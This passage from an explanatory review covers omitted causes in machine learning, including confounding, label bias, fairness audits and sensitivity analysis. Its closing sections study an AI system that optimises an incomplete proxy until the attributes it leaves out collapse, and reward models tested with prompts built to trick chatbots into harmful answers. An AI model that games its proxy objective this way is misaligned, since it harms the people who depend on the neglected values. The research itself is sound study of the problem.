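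This is a fair criticism of any claim that the study disproves the theory, though Nastl and Hardt say they make no such claim. It is less helpful to developers, who also have to judge from incomplete knowledge which inputs are causes, and whose records also leave some causes out. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that the study should have checked each input's stability first, but a developer can do that only with labelled data from more than one population.

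### How a missing cause can reverse a real effect

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, explain the 16-dataset result by hidden confounding. Suppose an unrecorded variable U affects both the inputs and the outcome. Even if the outcome depends on X and U in exactly the same way everywhere, its average given X alone is

**E[Y | X] = the sum, over values u of U, of E[Y | X, U = u] × P(U = u | X).**

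If U is more common in a new population, the last term changes, and so does the relation between X and the outcome. X can therefore be an unreliable predictor there even if it is a real cause.

In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, the outcome rises with X in every population, but a line fitted to the combined data slopes downwards. To see how this can happen, suppose a drug raises a recovery score by 2 points per unit of dose, and severe illness, which nobody records, lowers the score by 20. Hospital A treats mild cases with low doses, and hospital B treats severe cases with high ones. The line that best fits both hospitals is 56 − 2 × dose, whose slope has the wrong sign.

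| Hospital | Illness | Dose | Actual score | Estimate from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mild | 1 | 52 | 54 |
| A | Mild | 3 | 56 | 50 |
| B | Severe | 5 | 40 | 46 |
| B | Severe | 7 | 44 | 42 |
| C (new) | Mild | 5 | 60 | 46 |
| C (new) | Mild | 7 | 64 | 42 |

The estimates are correct on average across hospitals A and B, but at hospital C, which gives high doses to mild cases, they are 14 and 22 points too low. Dose is the only input and it causes recovery, so restricting the inputs to causes would not have prevented the error.

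Adding each hospital's average dose as an input restores the correct slope of 2, because the model can then compare patients within a hospital. But the estimates at hospital C are still 20 points too low, because the model has learned that hospitals with high doses have severe cases. A better input would be whether the patient arrived by ambulance. The ambulance has no effect on recovery, but if all severe cases and no mild cases arrive that way, this input can replace severity, the missing cause, and the model can predict every score in the table exactly.

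Reddy and colleagues' simulation showed the same pattern. Adding summary statistics for each population recovered the right slope, and adding an input related to the confounder further improved predictions in new populations. A model that included the confounder itself did best. IRM and group DRO made much the same error as the ordinary line.

### Evidence for the hidden-confounder explanation

The researchers also trained models on real datasets from the benchmark that supplied most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, and sorted the inputs in the same way. The table gives average accuracy in new populations. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many small decision trees.

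| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

These results are averages over five random settings of each method, so careful tuning might change the ranking. They are consistent with the earlier finding that the strictly causal inputs are too few, but they only modestly support the idea that non-causal inputs make up for missing causes. Almost all of XGBoost's improvement came from adding inputs that may well be causes, and the neural network and group DRO did slightly worse when the remaining inputs were added.

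The evidence for hidden confounding is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much the outcome still depends on the population once the inputs are known, and took the results as a sign of hidden confounding. Seven of their eight estimates are above 1.8, but the true values cannot be that large because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information.

They also offer a proof that models should learn relations specific to each population. It assumes that when the inputs cause the outcome, knowing the inputs never strengthens the statistical link between population and outcome, and knowing the outcome never weakens the link between population and inputs. In information theory, the two links always change by the same amount, so both assumptions can hold only if neither link changes. The proof therefore covers only that special case. The simulation and the simple argument about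 U do not depend on the proof, and they are the better reasons to take hidden confounding seriously.

### Employment in West Virginia and Maryland

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) deliberately created a conditional shift by leaving education, a cause of employment, out of a model that predicted whether a person had a job. They trained the model on 2018 census data from West Virginia. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland.

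People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. Suppose that a degree raises the chance of having a job by 20 percentage points, and that among people with the same records, 20% of those in West Virginia and 40% of those in Maryland have a degree. The model's estimates reflect West Virginia's share, so in Maryland they are 0.2 × (40 − 20) = 4 percentage points too low on average.

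The researchers then worked as if they did not know the cause. Like SHIFT, their method separates the effect of a conditional shift from the effect of a change in the mix of people. It can compare outcomes only for people whose records are common in both states. To find them, it trains a second model to predict a person's state from their record, and gives the most weight to people whose state is hard to predict.

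The method attributed a substantial part of the loss to a conditional shift, which would lead an analyst to look for a missing variable. When Cai and colleagues added education and retrained the model on West Virginia's data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, and they didn't need to collect enough Maryland data to train a new model. But they knew to restore education because they had removed it, and the diagnosis alone would not have identified it.

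A second experiment suggests why forcing a model to ignore differences between populations can fail. Cai and colleagues studied a method that trains a network to represent older and newer satellite images in similar ways. The method reduced the loss from changes in the images but increased the loss from changes in how the land-use labels related to those representations. Overall, it did no better on new images than standard training.

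### How common these shifts are

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, introduced WhyShift, a collection of tests, to measure how often such changes occur. It covers income, changes of address, public health insurance, taxi journeys and traffic accidents, mostly with models trained in one place and used in another. The researchers used Cai and colleagues' method to divide up the loss in 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In one passage, the paper attributes most of the loss to a conditional shift in 80% of the pairs; in another, it gives the figure as 87.2%.

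An expanded version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. Conditional shifts were still the most common, and methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones. The results may not apply to images or text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed to predict the label.

These findings complicate Nastl and Hardt's advice to train the best possible model on all available inputs. That works well if populations differ mainly in their mix of people, because the best predictor is then the same everywhere. With a conditional shift, a developer can't rely on results from the original population to choose a model. Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy in the old population against accuracy in the new one for thousands of models. Accuracy in the old population explained 84% of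 the variation in accuracy in the new one when they changed only the mix of ages, but 19% when they moved models from California to Puerto Rico.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether adding a missing variable could restore the accuracy lost in the move to Puerto Rico. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and XGBoost's accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points. The researchers searched for the people whose outcomes had changed most and found many university graduates in business, management and education. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers added a census measure of English proficiency. With that measure included, accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

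Adding the same variable did not significantly improve the models when they were moved from California to South Dakota. The improvement in Puerto Rico does not prove that language was the missing cause, because wages, jobs and living costs there also differ from California's. Poor English may only have been a sign that a person lived in a different economy. If so, it was a stand-in of the kind Reddy and colleagues describe, and it might fail in another Spanish-speaking place with higher wages.

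### What would settle the dispute

A fair test needs populations that differ enough for non-causal inputs to mislead a model. Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, show that the non-causal links have to reverse in the new population or become much weaker relative to the noise. Many tests may not meet this condition. If models that use all the inputs do better on those tests, that is only weak evidence about what would happen after a larger change.

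Nastl and Hardt think the burden is on supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where those methods succeed. They suggest two candidates: deaths among pneumonia patients treated outside hospital, and hospital deaths after a change of computer system. The pneumonia case would have to test more than the choice of inputs, because a model that used only causes as inputs would keep asthma and still rate asthma patients as safe.

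Researchers could also choose the causal inputs before seeing any results, then compare four models: one with only those inputs, one that adds likely stand-ins for missing causes, one with every available input, and one that includes the missing cause itself where researchers can collect it. If the stand-ins account for most of the gain from using every input, Reddy and colleagues are probably right about why the extra inputs help. If the gain disappears once the records include the main causes, the causal theory was sound and the earlier tests lacked the data it requires. The amount of data also matters, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, from June 2026, is about that question.

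A hospital or government agency can label a small sample from its own population and compare the candidate models directly, without waiting for the general question to be settled. In the Puerto Rico test, Liu and colleagues found that choosing model settings with local data substantially improved both tree-based and robust methods. Adding 250 local cases to the training data also helped, and helped more when the cases came from the group whose outcomes had changed most.

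## Whether data can reveal what was left out

The researchers who added English proficiency to the income models for Puerto Rico used the location of the errors to guess what was missing. Supporters of group-by-group correction think this often works, and can cite the radiologist who discovered the chest drains by looking through a network's mistakes. Advocates of causal reasoning reply that different omissions can produce identical errors, so identifying the missing cause requires knowledge from outside the data.

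### Two explanations for the same records

Suppose a health service covers a northern and a southern district of equal size, and a group of patients have identical records apart from their district. Within a year, doctors diagnose diabetes in 20% of the northern patients and 10% of the southern ones.

One explanation is that diabetes is half as common in the south because of diet, which nobody records. Another is that it is equally common in both districts, but southern doctors order fewer blood tests and miss half the cases. The data are missing an input if the first explanation is right and have a biased target if the second is. A model without the district as an input predicts 15% for everyone.

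| | Diabetes is rarer in the south | Southern doctors miss half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| True rate in the north | 20% | 20% |
| True rate in the south | 10% | 20% |
| Diagnosed rate in the south | 10% | 10% |
| Southern estimates without district as an input | 5 points too high | 5 points too low |
| Southern estimates with district as an input | Correct | 10 points too low |

Adding the district removes the error if diabetes is rarer in the south, and doubles the southern error if doctors are missing cases. The developer cannot tell from the records which will happen, because both explanations predict the same records for any number of patients. If there are no false diagnoses, the records reveal only a product:

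**diagnosed rate = true rate × share of cases diagnosed.**

A diagnosed rate of 10% is consistent with any true rate of 10% or more. Statisticians call a quantity unidentified when different values of it fit the data equally well.

Even with an accurate target, a group's mean error is not enough to identify the omitted cause. The mean error is the effect of the cause multiplied by how much more common the cause is in the group than among everyone with the same records. An error of 2 units could therefore come from a condition that adds 10 units and is 20 percentage points more common in the group, or from one that adds 4 units and is 50 percentage points more common.

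### When a biased label hides a missing input

Isley and colleagues argue that label bias and omitted variables often cause indistinguishable problems in practice. Their model of admissions officers' scores rated male versions of applications 0.67 points lower than female ones, probably because the text conversion had missed something relevant. They then treated the officers' scores as the truth and biased them by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting the same average from women's.

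For a model trained on the altered scores, their formula gives

**male version's score − female version's score = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912.**

The first term comes from the missing information and the second from the biased labels. The figure 0.912 measures how strongly the converted text reveals gender. Switching an application from female to male raises the estimated probability that the applicant is a man by about 91 percentage points.

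The two terms cancel when b is about 0.37. An auditor who swapped names and pronouns would then find no gap, although the labels would favour men by about 0.74 points and the inputs would still be incomplete. A gap of −0.67 is also ambiguous, because labels biased against men could produce it even if no information were missing.

A wrong diagnosis can lead to a harmful fix. Someone who blamed the officers for the original gap might average the model's predictions for the male and female versions of each application, which necessarily removes the gap. When the researchers tried this, it penalised women, because their apparent advantage had reflected real qualifications that the text conversion missed.

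The researchers' own solution replaced the text conversion with a rubric of 396 measures that admissions staff consider relevant, including grades in particular courses, work experience and the strength of recommendation letters. Language models scored every application on each measure. The researchers then compared the applicants that each model ranked in the top 20%. With b at 2.5, the original model selected almost no women. The share of women that the rubric model selected stayed stable, and its selected applicants had higher true scores than the other models' did at every level of bias. It predicted the biased scores less accurately than the other models but the true scores more accurately.

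The experiment favours the rubric because the officers whose scores counted as the truth also helped decide what the rubric included. The artificial bias was also simple, since it depended only on gender. Biased labels can still lead a rubric model to give a relevant measure too little weight. If women do more public service, for example, labels biased against women may make public service look less valuable. The method works best where experts know what matters but past decisions did not follow it. It helps less in a hospital whose doctors have not recognised the missing cause.

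### What a performance gap means

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* shows that even the best possible model, trained on unlimited and representative data, will generally perform unequally across groups that differ. A gap in accuracy between groups, which auditors commonly treat as a sign of unfairness, can therefore be misleading.

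Suppose such a model is wrong in 5% of cases with a clear test result and 50% of cases with an unclear one, whichever group the patient belongs to. If 20% of group A and 60% of group B have unclear results, the error rates are 14% and 32%. The rates differ only because unclear results are more common in group B.

One proposed method reweights the whole population to match one group's mix of some variable, then compares its error rate with that group's. In the example, giving the whole population group B's mix of test results raises its error rate to 32%, the same as group B's, so the mix of results explains the gap.

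Whether this kind of comparison removes the gap depends on what differs between the groups. The table covers models that do not use group membership.

| What differs between the groups | Example | Comparison that removes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | One group is older, but age has the same effect in both | People with the same inputs |
| How common the outcome is | A disease is more common in one group, but its symptoms are the same | People with the same outcome |
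| An unrecorded cause of the outcome | People with the same records fall ill more often in one group | Neither |
| How the outcome appears in the inputs | The same disease produces different symptoms | Neither |

These comparisons can rule out some explanations. If a gap remains among people with the same inputs, the mix of inputs does not fully explain it. But an unrecorded cause and a difference in symptoms can each leave a gap under either comparison, so an analyst needs medical knowledge to tell them apart.

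The researchers tried the method on American census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in the recorded inputs explained much of the gap between groups in how well income was predicted, but generally not the gaps for public health insurance coverage. Adding race or ethnicity as an input improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that the data used to predict coverage lack something relevant that varies between groups, but it does not show what that is.

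Inputs can be incomplete even when a gap disappears after reweighting. In the example with unclear test results, some unrecorded condition might determine who is ill and be equally common among the unclear cases in both groups. A second test that measured this condition could remove up to 10 points of error in group A and 30 in group B. The comparison also cannot show that a model is good, since a model that ignored its inputs could also have no gap after reweighting.

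The records may be unrepresentative in a way that no comparison within them can detect. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups, A and B, have a disease, but half the healthy people in group B never visit a clinic. Of every 1,000 people in group B, the clinics see 100 who are ill and 450 who are healthy, so 18% of the group's patients have the disease. A model that predicts 18% for group B is calibrated on the clinics' records but 8 points too high for the group as a whole.

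### Explanations that are less reliable for one group

Developers sometimes look for the source of an error with explanation tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Many of these tools fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, measured how closely the simple model matched the complicated one for different groups. In simulations, leaving out inputs widened the gap between groups, especially when the complicated model was a neural network. Tests on census income data gave consistent results. When a cause is missing, and a developer most needs an explanation, the explanation may therefore be less reliable for one group.

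Even a perfectly faithful explanation would cover only the model's inputs. An explanation of Amazon's hiring algorithm could have identified "women's" as a reason for a low score, but it could not have shown whether the word got its weight from biased recruiters or from a qualification missing from the inputs.

### How strong the missing cause would have to be

Analysts who cannot identify an omitted cause can still use sensitivity analysis to ask how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends this method from simple regressions to estimates that use machine learning.

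Suppose an analyst wants the average effect of a treatment on an outcome and has adjusted for the recorded inputs, but not for an omitted cause U that may affect both. In the simplest version, where a unit of treatment has the same effect for everyone, the bias satisfies

**|bias| ≤ |ρ| × √(r_Y × r_D / (1 − r_D)) × S.**

The factors have the following meanings:

- r_Y is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that U explains, after the treatment and the recorded inputs have explained what they can.
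- r_D is the share of the remaining variation in the treatment that U explains, after accounting for the recorded inputs.
- ρ is the correlation between the errors that omitting U causes in the two parts of the analysis. It lies between −1 and 1, and if it is zero, even a strong omitted cause produces no bias.
- S is the square root of the outcome's remaining variance divided by the treatment's remaining variance. The data determine S, while the analyst has to choose limits for the other three factors.

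Recorded inputs that predict the outcome well make S smaller, because they leave less for an omitted cause to explain. Inputs that predict the treatment well make S larger. They leave little variation in treatment among otherwise similar people, so an omitted cause can distort the comparison more.

Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the method to 401(k) plans, the tax-favoured retirement accounts that American employers can offer. In a 1991 survey, people eligible for a plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than ineligible people. Adjusting for income, age, education and other recorded differences reduced the estimated effect to $9,002. But the survey recorded little about employers. A firm that offers a plan might also add money to its workers' accounts, for instance, so part of the estimated effect could reflect the kind of firm people work for.

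To choose limits for this omission, the researchers considered how much assets would vary if employers made the maximum matching contribution, 5% of income, for three years. They assumed that unrecorded features of firms could raise the explained share of variation in assets from 28% to 31%, and in eligibility from 11.4% to 13.9%. This gives

r_Y = 3 / 72 = 4.2% and r_D = 2.5 / 88.6 = 2.8%.

The published results imply that S is about $121,000. With ρ at its worst possible value of 1, the largest bias is

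√(0.042 × 0.028 / 0.972) × $121,000 ≈ $4,200.

The average effect is then between about $4,800 and $13,200. Allowing for sampling error as well lowers the bottom of the range to $2,497. The reported "robustness value" is 5.4%, which means that firm characteristics cannot bring the lower confidence limit down to zero if they explain less than 5.4% of the remaining variation in both eligibility and assets.

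Whether 5.4% is a lot depends on the subject, so the researchers compared it with the strength of variables in the survey. An omitted cause as strong as income could overturn the result, but one a quarter as strong could not. They argue that no feature of a firm is likely to predict job choice as well as income does. This judgement about the labour market is reasonable, but the survey cannot confirm it.

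The marginal sensitivity model instead requires a judgement about how much the omitted cause can change any person's odds of treatment. If the limit is a factor of 1.5, then r_D / (1 − r_D) can be at most (1.5 − 1)² / (4 × 1.5) = 0.042 in the simple version above. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that bounding an average effect requires only a limit on the average, not one for every person.

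That makes the method easier to use, but it doesn't protect against concentrated error. The researchers can bound average effects within recorded groups, and did so for each quarter of the income distribution. Under their assumptions, the range for the second-lowest quarter extended slightly below zero. The method does not bound the error for an individual or an unrecorded subgroup.

Suppose an unrecorded condition affects 1% of people, adds 10 units to their outcome, and is unrelated to their treatment and their records. If the noise has a variance of 100, the condition explains about 1% of the remaining variation in the outcome and does not bias the estimate of the average treatment effect. But predictions for the people who have the condition are, on average, 9.9 units too low.

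### Police stops and the danger of controlling for too much

An analyst who worries about omitted causes may adjust for every variable in the data. In studies of discrimination, this can hide the discrimination they are meant to detect, a problem the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias.

The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school diploma for promotion. The court found that the requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a simple model of the case in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. Suppose 30% of Black employees and 70% of White employees have diplomas, and experience is the same in both groups. Only employees with diplomas can be promoted, and on average half of them are, so 15%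 of Black employees and 35% of White employees are promoted.

Among employees with the same experience, the racial gap is 20 percentage points. There is no gap among those who also have the same diploma status. Both calculations are correct. To choose between them, a court has to decide whether the diploma is a legitimate requirement, and evidence on job performance can inform that decision.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, applies this reasoning to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked the person for weapons during some of these stops. The researchers used all the recorded information to estimate each person's risk of carrying a weapon, then compared how often officers frisked people of different races with the same estimated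 risk. The table gives the odds of being frisked relative to those for White pedestrians.

| People compared | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stopped | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |
| Same recorded circumstances | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
| Same estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Same estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for every recorded circumstance made the disparity look small. Some of those circumstances, such as "furtive movements", were correlated with race but were weak predictors of whether someone had a weapon. The risk-adjusted disparity was larger than the raw one because White pedestrians who were stopped were more likely to be armed (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians).

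Those rates suggest that officers needed less evidence to stop Black and Hispanic people, but a difference in averages is weak evidence by itself. In a lending example from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either 99% or 50%. A bank that lends to everyone with a chance above 90% applies the same standard to both groups. Its Black borrowers still repay more often, which could look like evidence that the bank held them to a higher standard.

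The risk estimates may also be wrong, because officers notice things they do not write down, such as a suspicious tone of voice. The researchers therefore supposed there was an unrecorded factor that could be present at any rate in each racial group. They allowed it to multiply the odds of a frisk, and the odds of finding a weapon, by up to three. Black and Hispanic pedestrians were still more likely to be frisked than White pedestrians with the same risk.

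To check that a factor of three was large enough, the researchers created artificial stops for which they knew the true disparity. They deleted 20 recorded variables, including whether the person fitted a suspect's description, and repeated the analysis. The resulting range easily contained the true disparity. This makes the finding more credible, as long as what officers left off their forms mattered no more than those 20 variables combined. The analysis also assumes that the factor has the same effect on everyone, and that finding weapons is the only legitimate reason for a frisk, apart from differences between locations.

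The later version replaces the imagined factor with a limit on the average error in the risk estimates. It calculates the largest and smallest disparities consistent with that limit and with the share of searched people in each group who had weapons. This requires fewer assumptions about what is missing. But an average error of half a percentage point could mean half a point for everyone, or 10 points for one person in 20 and none for the rest.

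### Evidence from outside the records

An organisation can learn more about an omission by collecting a different kind of evidence, such as the judgement of people who see the cases directly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test of whether experts use information that a model lacks. The test pairs cases with the same inputs and checks whether the experts' predictions fit the outcomes better than the same predictions randomly swapped within each pair.

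For example, suppose a hospital has 100 pairs of patients with matching records. In each pair, one patient became seriously ill, and a doctor had predicted illness for exactly one of the two. A doctor relying only on the records would pick the right patient in about 50 pairs. If the doctor picked correctly in 65 or more, which would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time, the hospital could conclude that the doctor had noticed something missing from the model's data.

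The researchers applied the test to emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. In deciding whom to admit, doctors appeared to use information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. A hospital that compared only accuracy might have replaced the doctors with the score and lost that information.

The test requires that the paired cases have matching model inputs and that their outcomes can be observed whatever the expert decided. It also fails if the expert's decision changes the outcome, as when doctors successfully treat the patients they expect to become ill. A positive result shows that useful information exists but does not identify it, so someone still has to ask the doctors what they noticed. A negative result may only mean that the doctors also missed the omitted cause.

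Comparing sites can help when they differ in how they record or treat cases. In the diabetes example, one southern clinic might already test every patient. If it diagnoses diabetes in 20% of patients whose records match those of patients elsewhere in the south, other doctors are probably missing cases. This assumes that the clinic's patients have the same true rate of diabetes as the others, which could be wrong if people with symptoms choose the clinic because it tests more.

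A randomised trial removes this doubt. The health service could test everyone at randomly chosen southern clinics and compare the diagnoses with those at the remaining clinics. With enough clinics, unrecorded differences such as diet should balance out between the two groups. If universal testing doubles the diagnosed rate, the original records were missing half the cases. The result applies to other districts only if doctors there miss cases at a similar rate. A trial also does not identify the unrecorded differences it balances.

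The cheapest option is often to measure the true outcome for a small random sample. In a test of 200 southern patients, the health service would expect about 20 cases if diabetes is rarer there and about 40 if doctors are missing half of them. If it took 30 or more cases to mean missed diagnoses and fewer to mean rarer diabetes, it would be wrong less than 5% of the time under either explanation. This works only if the sample is random, the people invited take the test, and the test is accurate in both districts.

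A sample of 200 patients can be enough to answer a question about the whole southern district, but it would include only about two people with a condition that affects 1% of patients. To find errors in such a small group, an auditor could sample more heavily from cases where doctors disagree with the model. This works if the doctors can recognise something about the affected patients, and the test of expert knowledge can help establish whether they can.

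## What to tell a system to optimise when something is missing

An optimiser may use up a resource that its objective leaves out. If a system sets a hospital's schedule and budget, and its objective counts appointments but not interpreting, it can improve its score by cutting interpreters' hours to pay for more appointments. A model that only predicts readmissions, without data on who needs an interpreter, will be wrong about some patients, but its errors do not reduce the number of interpreters.

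Adding inputs does not solve this problem. If the hospital adds each patient's language to the data, the scheduler can better identify which appointments take longest and offer fewer of those appointments. Researchers who blame the target would add the missing term to the objective. Researchers who want to measure more have a stronger case when developers infer the objective from people's choices, because the data often omit who made each choice and why. Supporters of group-by-group correction would check how each group fares. Advocates of causal reasoning would ask what people would have chosen in situations the data do not cover.

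### A model of an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse the problem with a simple model:

1. A person values several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. For a system that recommends videos, these might be advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community.
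2. All the attributes draw on shared resources, such as users' attention. Once the resources are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another.
3. The designer gives the system a proxy objective that counts only some of the attributes.
4. The system keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go, or raises it forever if it has no maximum.

If this process converges, every uncounted attribute ends at its minimum, because the system could lower any uncounted attribute still above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise a counted one.

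The minimum may be tolerable, so this result alone does not imply a disaster. The main theorem gives two conditions under which true utility falls below any level one cares to name. Moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than that level, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The paper also gives a simpler test for the first of these conditions. It holds if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, if raising an attribute always uses some minimum amount of resources per unit, and if the following ratio never rises and shrinks towards zero as the attribute increases:

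**sensitivity = extra utility from a little more of the attribute ÷ extra resources it uses.**

For example, suppose a video platform can trade watch time, x, against community well-being, y, as long as x + y is at most 4. A level s of either attribute adds 1 − 2^(−s) to utility, so each extra unit is worth half as much as the one before. A negative level means the platform is doing harm. The objective includes only watch time.

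| Watch time (x) | Well-being (y) | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.98 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | 0.996 | −14.0 |

Every step raises the proxy. True utility also rises at first, peaks when the two attributes are equal, and then falls faster and faster. If well-being could not drop below zero, true utility would end where it started, at 0.94.

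Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example uses the four attributes of the recommendation system. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, true utility rises briefly and then falls below its starting level. The same happens with every other pair. The loss is limited, because the system ends with about 7.1 of each counted attribute and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1 out of a possible 20.

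Economists had studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get less of what the tests miss, and a fixed salary can work better. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links this literature to the design of AI objectives. Unlike a teacher, who may still care about the unmeasured part of the job, the system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model responds only to its proxy.

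### Who bears the loss

The model has only one person in it. In a population, the loss falls mainly on the people who depend most on the omitted attribute. Suppose a system makes everyone better off by a through the attributes it counts, and lowers the omitted attribute by d. If person i loses wᵢ for each unit of that attribute, the person's utility changes by a − wᵢd. For any group G,

**mean change in G − mean change overall = −d × (E[w | G] − E[w]).**

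This has the same form as the formula for an omitted input, with dependence on the attribute in place of the average level of the missing cause.

Suppose the hospital's scheduler cuts interpreting by 2 hours and uses the money for appointments worth 1 unit of benefit to every patient. A tenth of the patients need an interpreter and lose 4 units for each hour cut, so they end up 7 units worse off, while everyone else is 1 unit better off. Average benefit rises by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 7 = 0.2, so a hospital that tracks only the average will count the new schedule as an improvement.

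### How pooling raters hides their differences

Developers of language models rarely write down a full objective. They learn one from people, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every response a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

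**P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).**

The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. They usually pool the raters' choices anonymously, so a response gets the same score whoever is asking.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's inputs "hidden context". It proves that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

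Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. One possible topic is the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the raters come from high-income families and 20% from low-income ones, and that the responses have these values to them:

| Response | Value to high-income students | Value to low-income students | Average value | Borda count |
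|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 90% |
| Pell Grant information | 5 | 20 | 8.0 | 60% |
| Campus life | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 0% |

The reward model ranks essay tips first. Essay tips are worth 1 unit more than information about the grant to each high-income student, but 18 units less to each low-income student. The comparisons record which response each rater prefers, but not by how much.

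Unlike a majority vote, a Borda count can rank a response first even when most raters prefer another. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Since 60% of raters prefer A to each alternative, its Borda count is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its Borda count is 70%, and the reward model ranks B first.

Pooling does little harm when the hidden context acts like noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking learned from pooled comparisons matches the ranking by average utility if the context shifts each response's value independently and with the same distribution, under a mild further condition. Problems arise when the context favours particular responses, as family income does here. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. However, average utility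 is not always the better guide, because it can give a few people with extreme preferences great influence.

### An experiment with two sets of instructions

The researchers tested their ideas on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters were told to choose the more helpful and honest response in about half of the comparisons, and the less harmful one in the rest. When the two halves are combined, the instruction each rater followed is a hidden context.

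They trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often the models agreed with raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
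|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models use the researchers' proposed remedy, distributional preference learning. They estimate a distribution of scores for each response, rather than a single score, to reflect how its value varies with the hidden context. The version in the table assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels. Cautious scoring ranks responses by the 1st percentile of their distributions, so a response that some raters would strongly reject ranks low. The improvement came from cautious scoring, because without it the distributional model preferred harmful answers more often than the standard one did.

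The method can also estimate how much hidden context a dataset contains. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. In a second version of the method, which fits a mean and a variance, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. The combined data scored clearly lower, but a developer who had only that data would have nothing to compare 0.53 with. The version in the table also gave 0.53, but for the harmlessness data alone. A low r² also does not identify the missing context. The researchers tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

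### When raters choose their own questions

Recording the hidden context may not be enough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the people who rate a chatbot's answers often wrote the prompts as well. Medical experts, for instance, ask specialised questions, receive technical answers and tend to like them. Expertise is then a confounder, because it affects both which answers people see and how they judge them. Training a reward model on these ratings gives it little evidence about how a layperson would judge the same answers.

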